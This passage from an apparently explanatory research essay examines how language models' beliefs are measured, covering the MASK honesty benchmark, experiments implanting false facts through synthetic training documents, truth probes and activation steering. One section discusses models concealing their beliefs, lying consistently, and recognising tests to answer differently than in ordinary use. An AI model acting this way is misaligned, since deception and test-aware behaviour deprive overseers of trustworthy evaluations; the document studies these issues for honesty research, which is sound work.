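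The benchmark defines a model's beliefs as its neutral answers, so it can't show that those answers are what the model really believes. One of its six categories has no neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompts in this category supply the relevant facts, so the model is assumed to believe them.

Ren and colleagues checked their classification by asking GPT-4o, in a follow-up without the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the classification in 83.6% of cases. This shows some consistency, but the follow-up is another neutral question to the same model. If neutral questions fail to reveal the model's beliefs, the follow-up may fail too.

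*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when people contradict themselves, their actions can show which statement they believe. A model that only converses takes no separate actions, so it is not obvious which of two contradictory statements to count as its belief. In MASK, the neutral answer is the better candidate because it also has to agree with the model's answers to related questions, but this consistency is only indirect evidence of belief.

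### Testing with implanted beliefs

Any measure of belief is hard to check because researchers normally know what is true but not what a model believes. If a model affirms a true answer, its verdict could be right for any of the reasons in the first table. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer a partial solution by giving models false beliefs on purpose. They know which falsehood they taught, so they can see which tests detect it.

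Their main method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles and textbooks, written as if a false claim were true. One set described a world in which bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, the researchers tested the original model with false claims in its prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. They also tried editing individual facts directly in the network, but this produced few consistent changes.

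| Test | False fact in the prompt | False fact in training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks and indirect questions | The model usually relies on it | The model usually relies on it |
| Direct challenges | The model often abandons it | The model usually keeps it |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually classifies it as true | Usually classifies it as true |
| Stricter probe trained on implanted facts | Detects that it is false | Detects that it is false unless it is very plausible |

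The model trained on documents used its false beliefs in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, it put the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. It also usually kept these beliefs when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. It usually kept them in a four-turn debate too, where another model pointed out contradictions.

Practical tasks and the ordinary probe can fail to distinguish a belief from going along with the prompt. In the comparison, they gave similar results for both methods, even though the prompted model often gave up the false fact when challenged. A single verdict would probably have the same weakness. Challenges separate the two methods better, but not perfectly, because a prompted model that abandons the false fact may just be following the newer instruction.

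A challenge can also miss a belief that affects the model's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A verification prompt is more like the error-finding task, so the model could have answered "no" while still using the false law in its calculations. It is hard to say which law such a model believes. The researchers found this kind of fragility mainly in facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

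Reasoning rarely changed the implanted beliefs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six false facts and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens, but no method of extending its reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs. In one chain of reasoning, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still chose 450°F. A model that was only predicting what people accept should have chosen 350°F. However, this is one example, and the training documents also described a world in which bakers accepted 450°F.

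The experiments are only a partial check, because knowing what a model learned from doesn't tell us what it believes. Slocum and colleagues decide whether an implanted fact is a belief by using the same kinds of tests they want to evaluate. They also asked open questions and had another model interpret the replies. To check P(True), researchers would need to ask the trained and the prompted models to verify both 350°F and 450°F, with and without a challenge.

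### Strategic answers and recognised tests

All these methods have trouble with a model that conceals what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that their definition of credence covers only "revealed belief" and fails for models that can lie. MASK would classify a model that gives the same false answer to every neutral question as honest but mistaken.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and answer differently from how it would in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because they could make a pressure prompt look like a test. Avoiding these names doesn't show how often models still recognised the test, and a neutral factual question with no apparent purpose may look even more like a test than a pressure prompt does.

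Behaviour can't show whether a verdict reflects a belief unless the model's goals are known. A model that says "yes" to Canberra might believe the answer and want to inform the user, or it might believe the answer is Sydney and want to mislead them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that biologists can usually assume an animal wants to eat, escape or mate, but nobody has a comparable list of goals for language models.

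Probing a model's internals avoids relying on its answers, but introduces other uncertainties. The stricter probe in Slocum and colleagues' experiments distinguished many implanted facts from real ones, but the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the implanted facts. The generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that difference.

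Changing a model's activations to make it more honest has a different problem, because the change may create a new belief instead of revealing a hidden one. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem about claims of sentience that a model makes after such a change. The models in that study tended to deny being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect their beliefs indicated that the denials were sincere.

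Researchers could also test this by teaching a model a false fact through documents, training it to deny that fact when asked, and checking whether any measure still detects the implanted belief. A failure to detect it would be hard to interpret, because the denial training might also have removed the belief.
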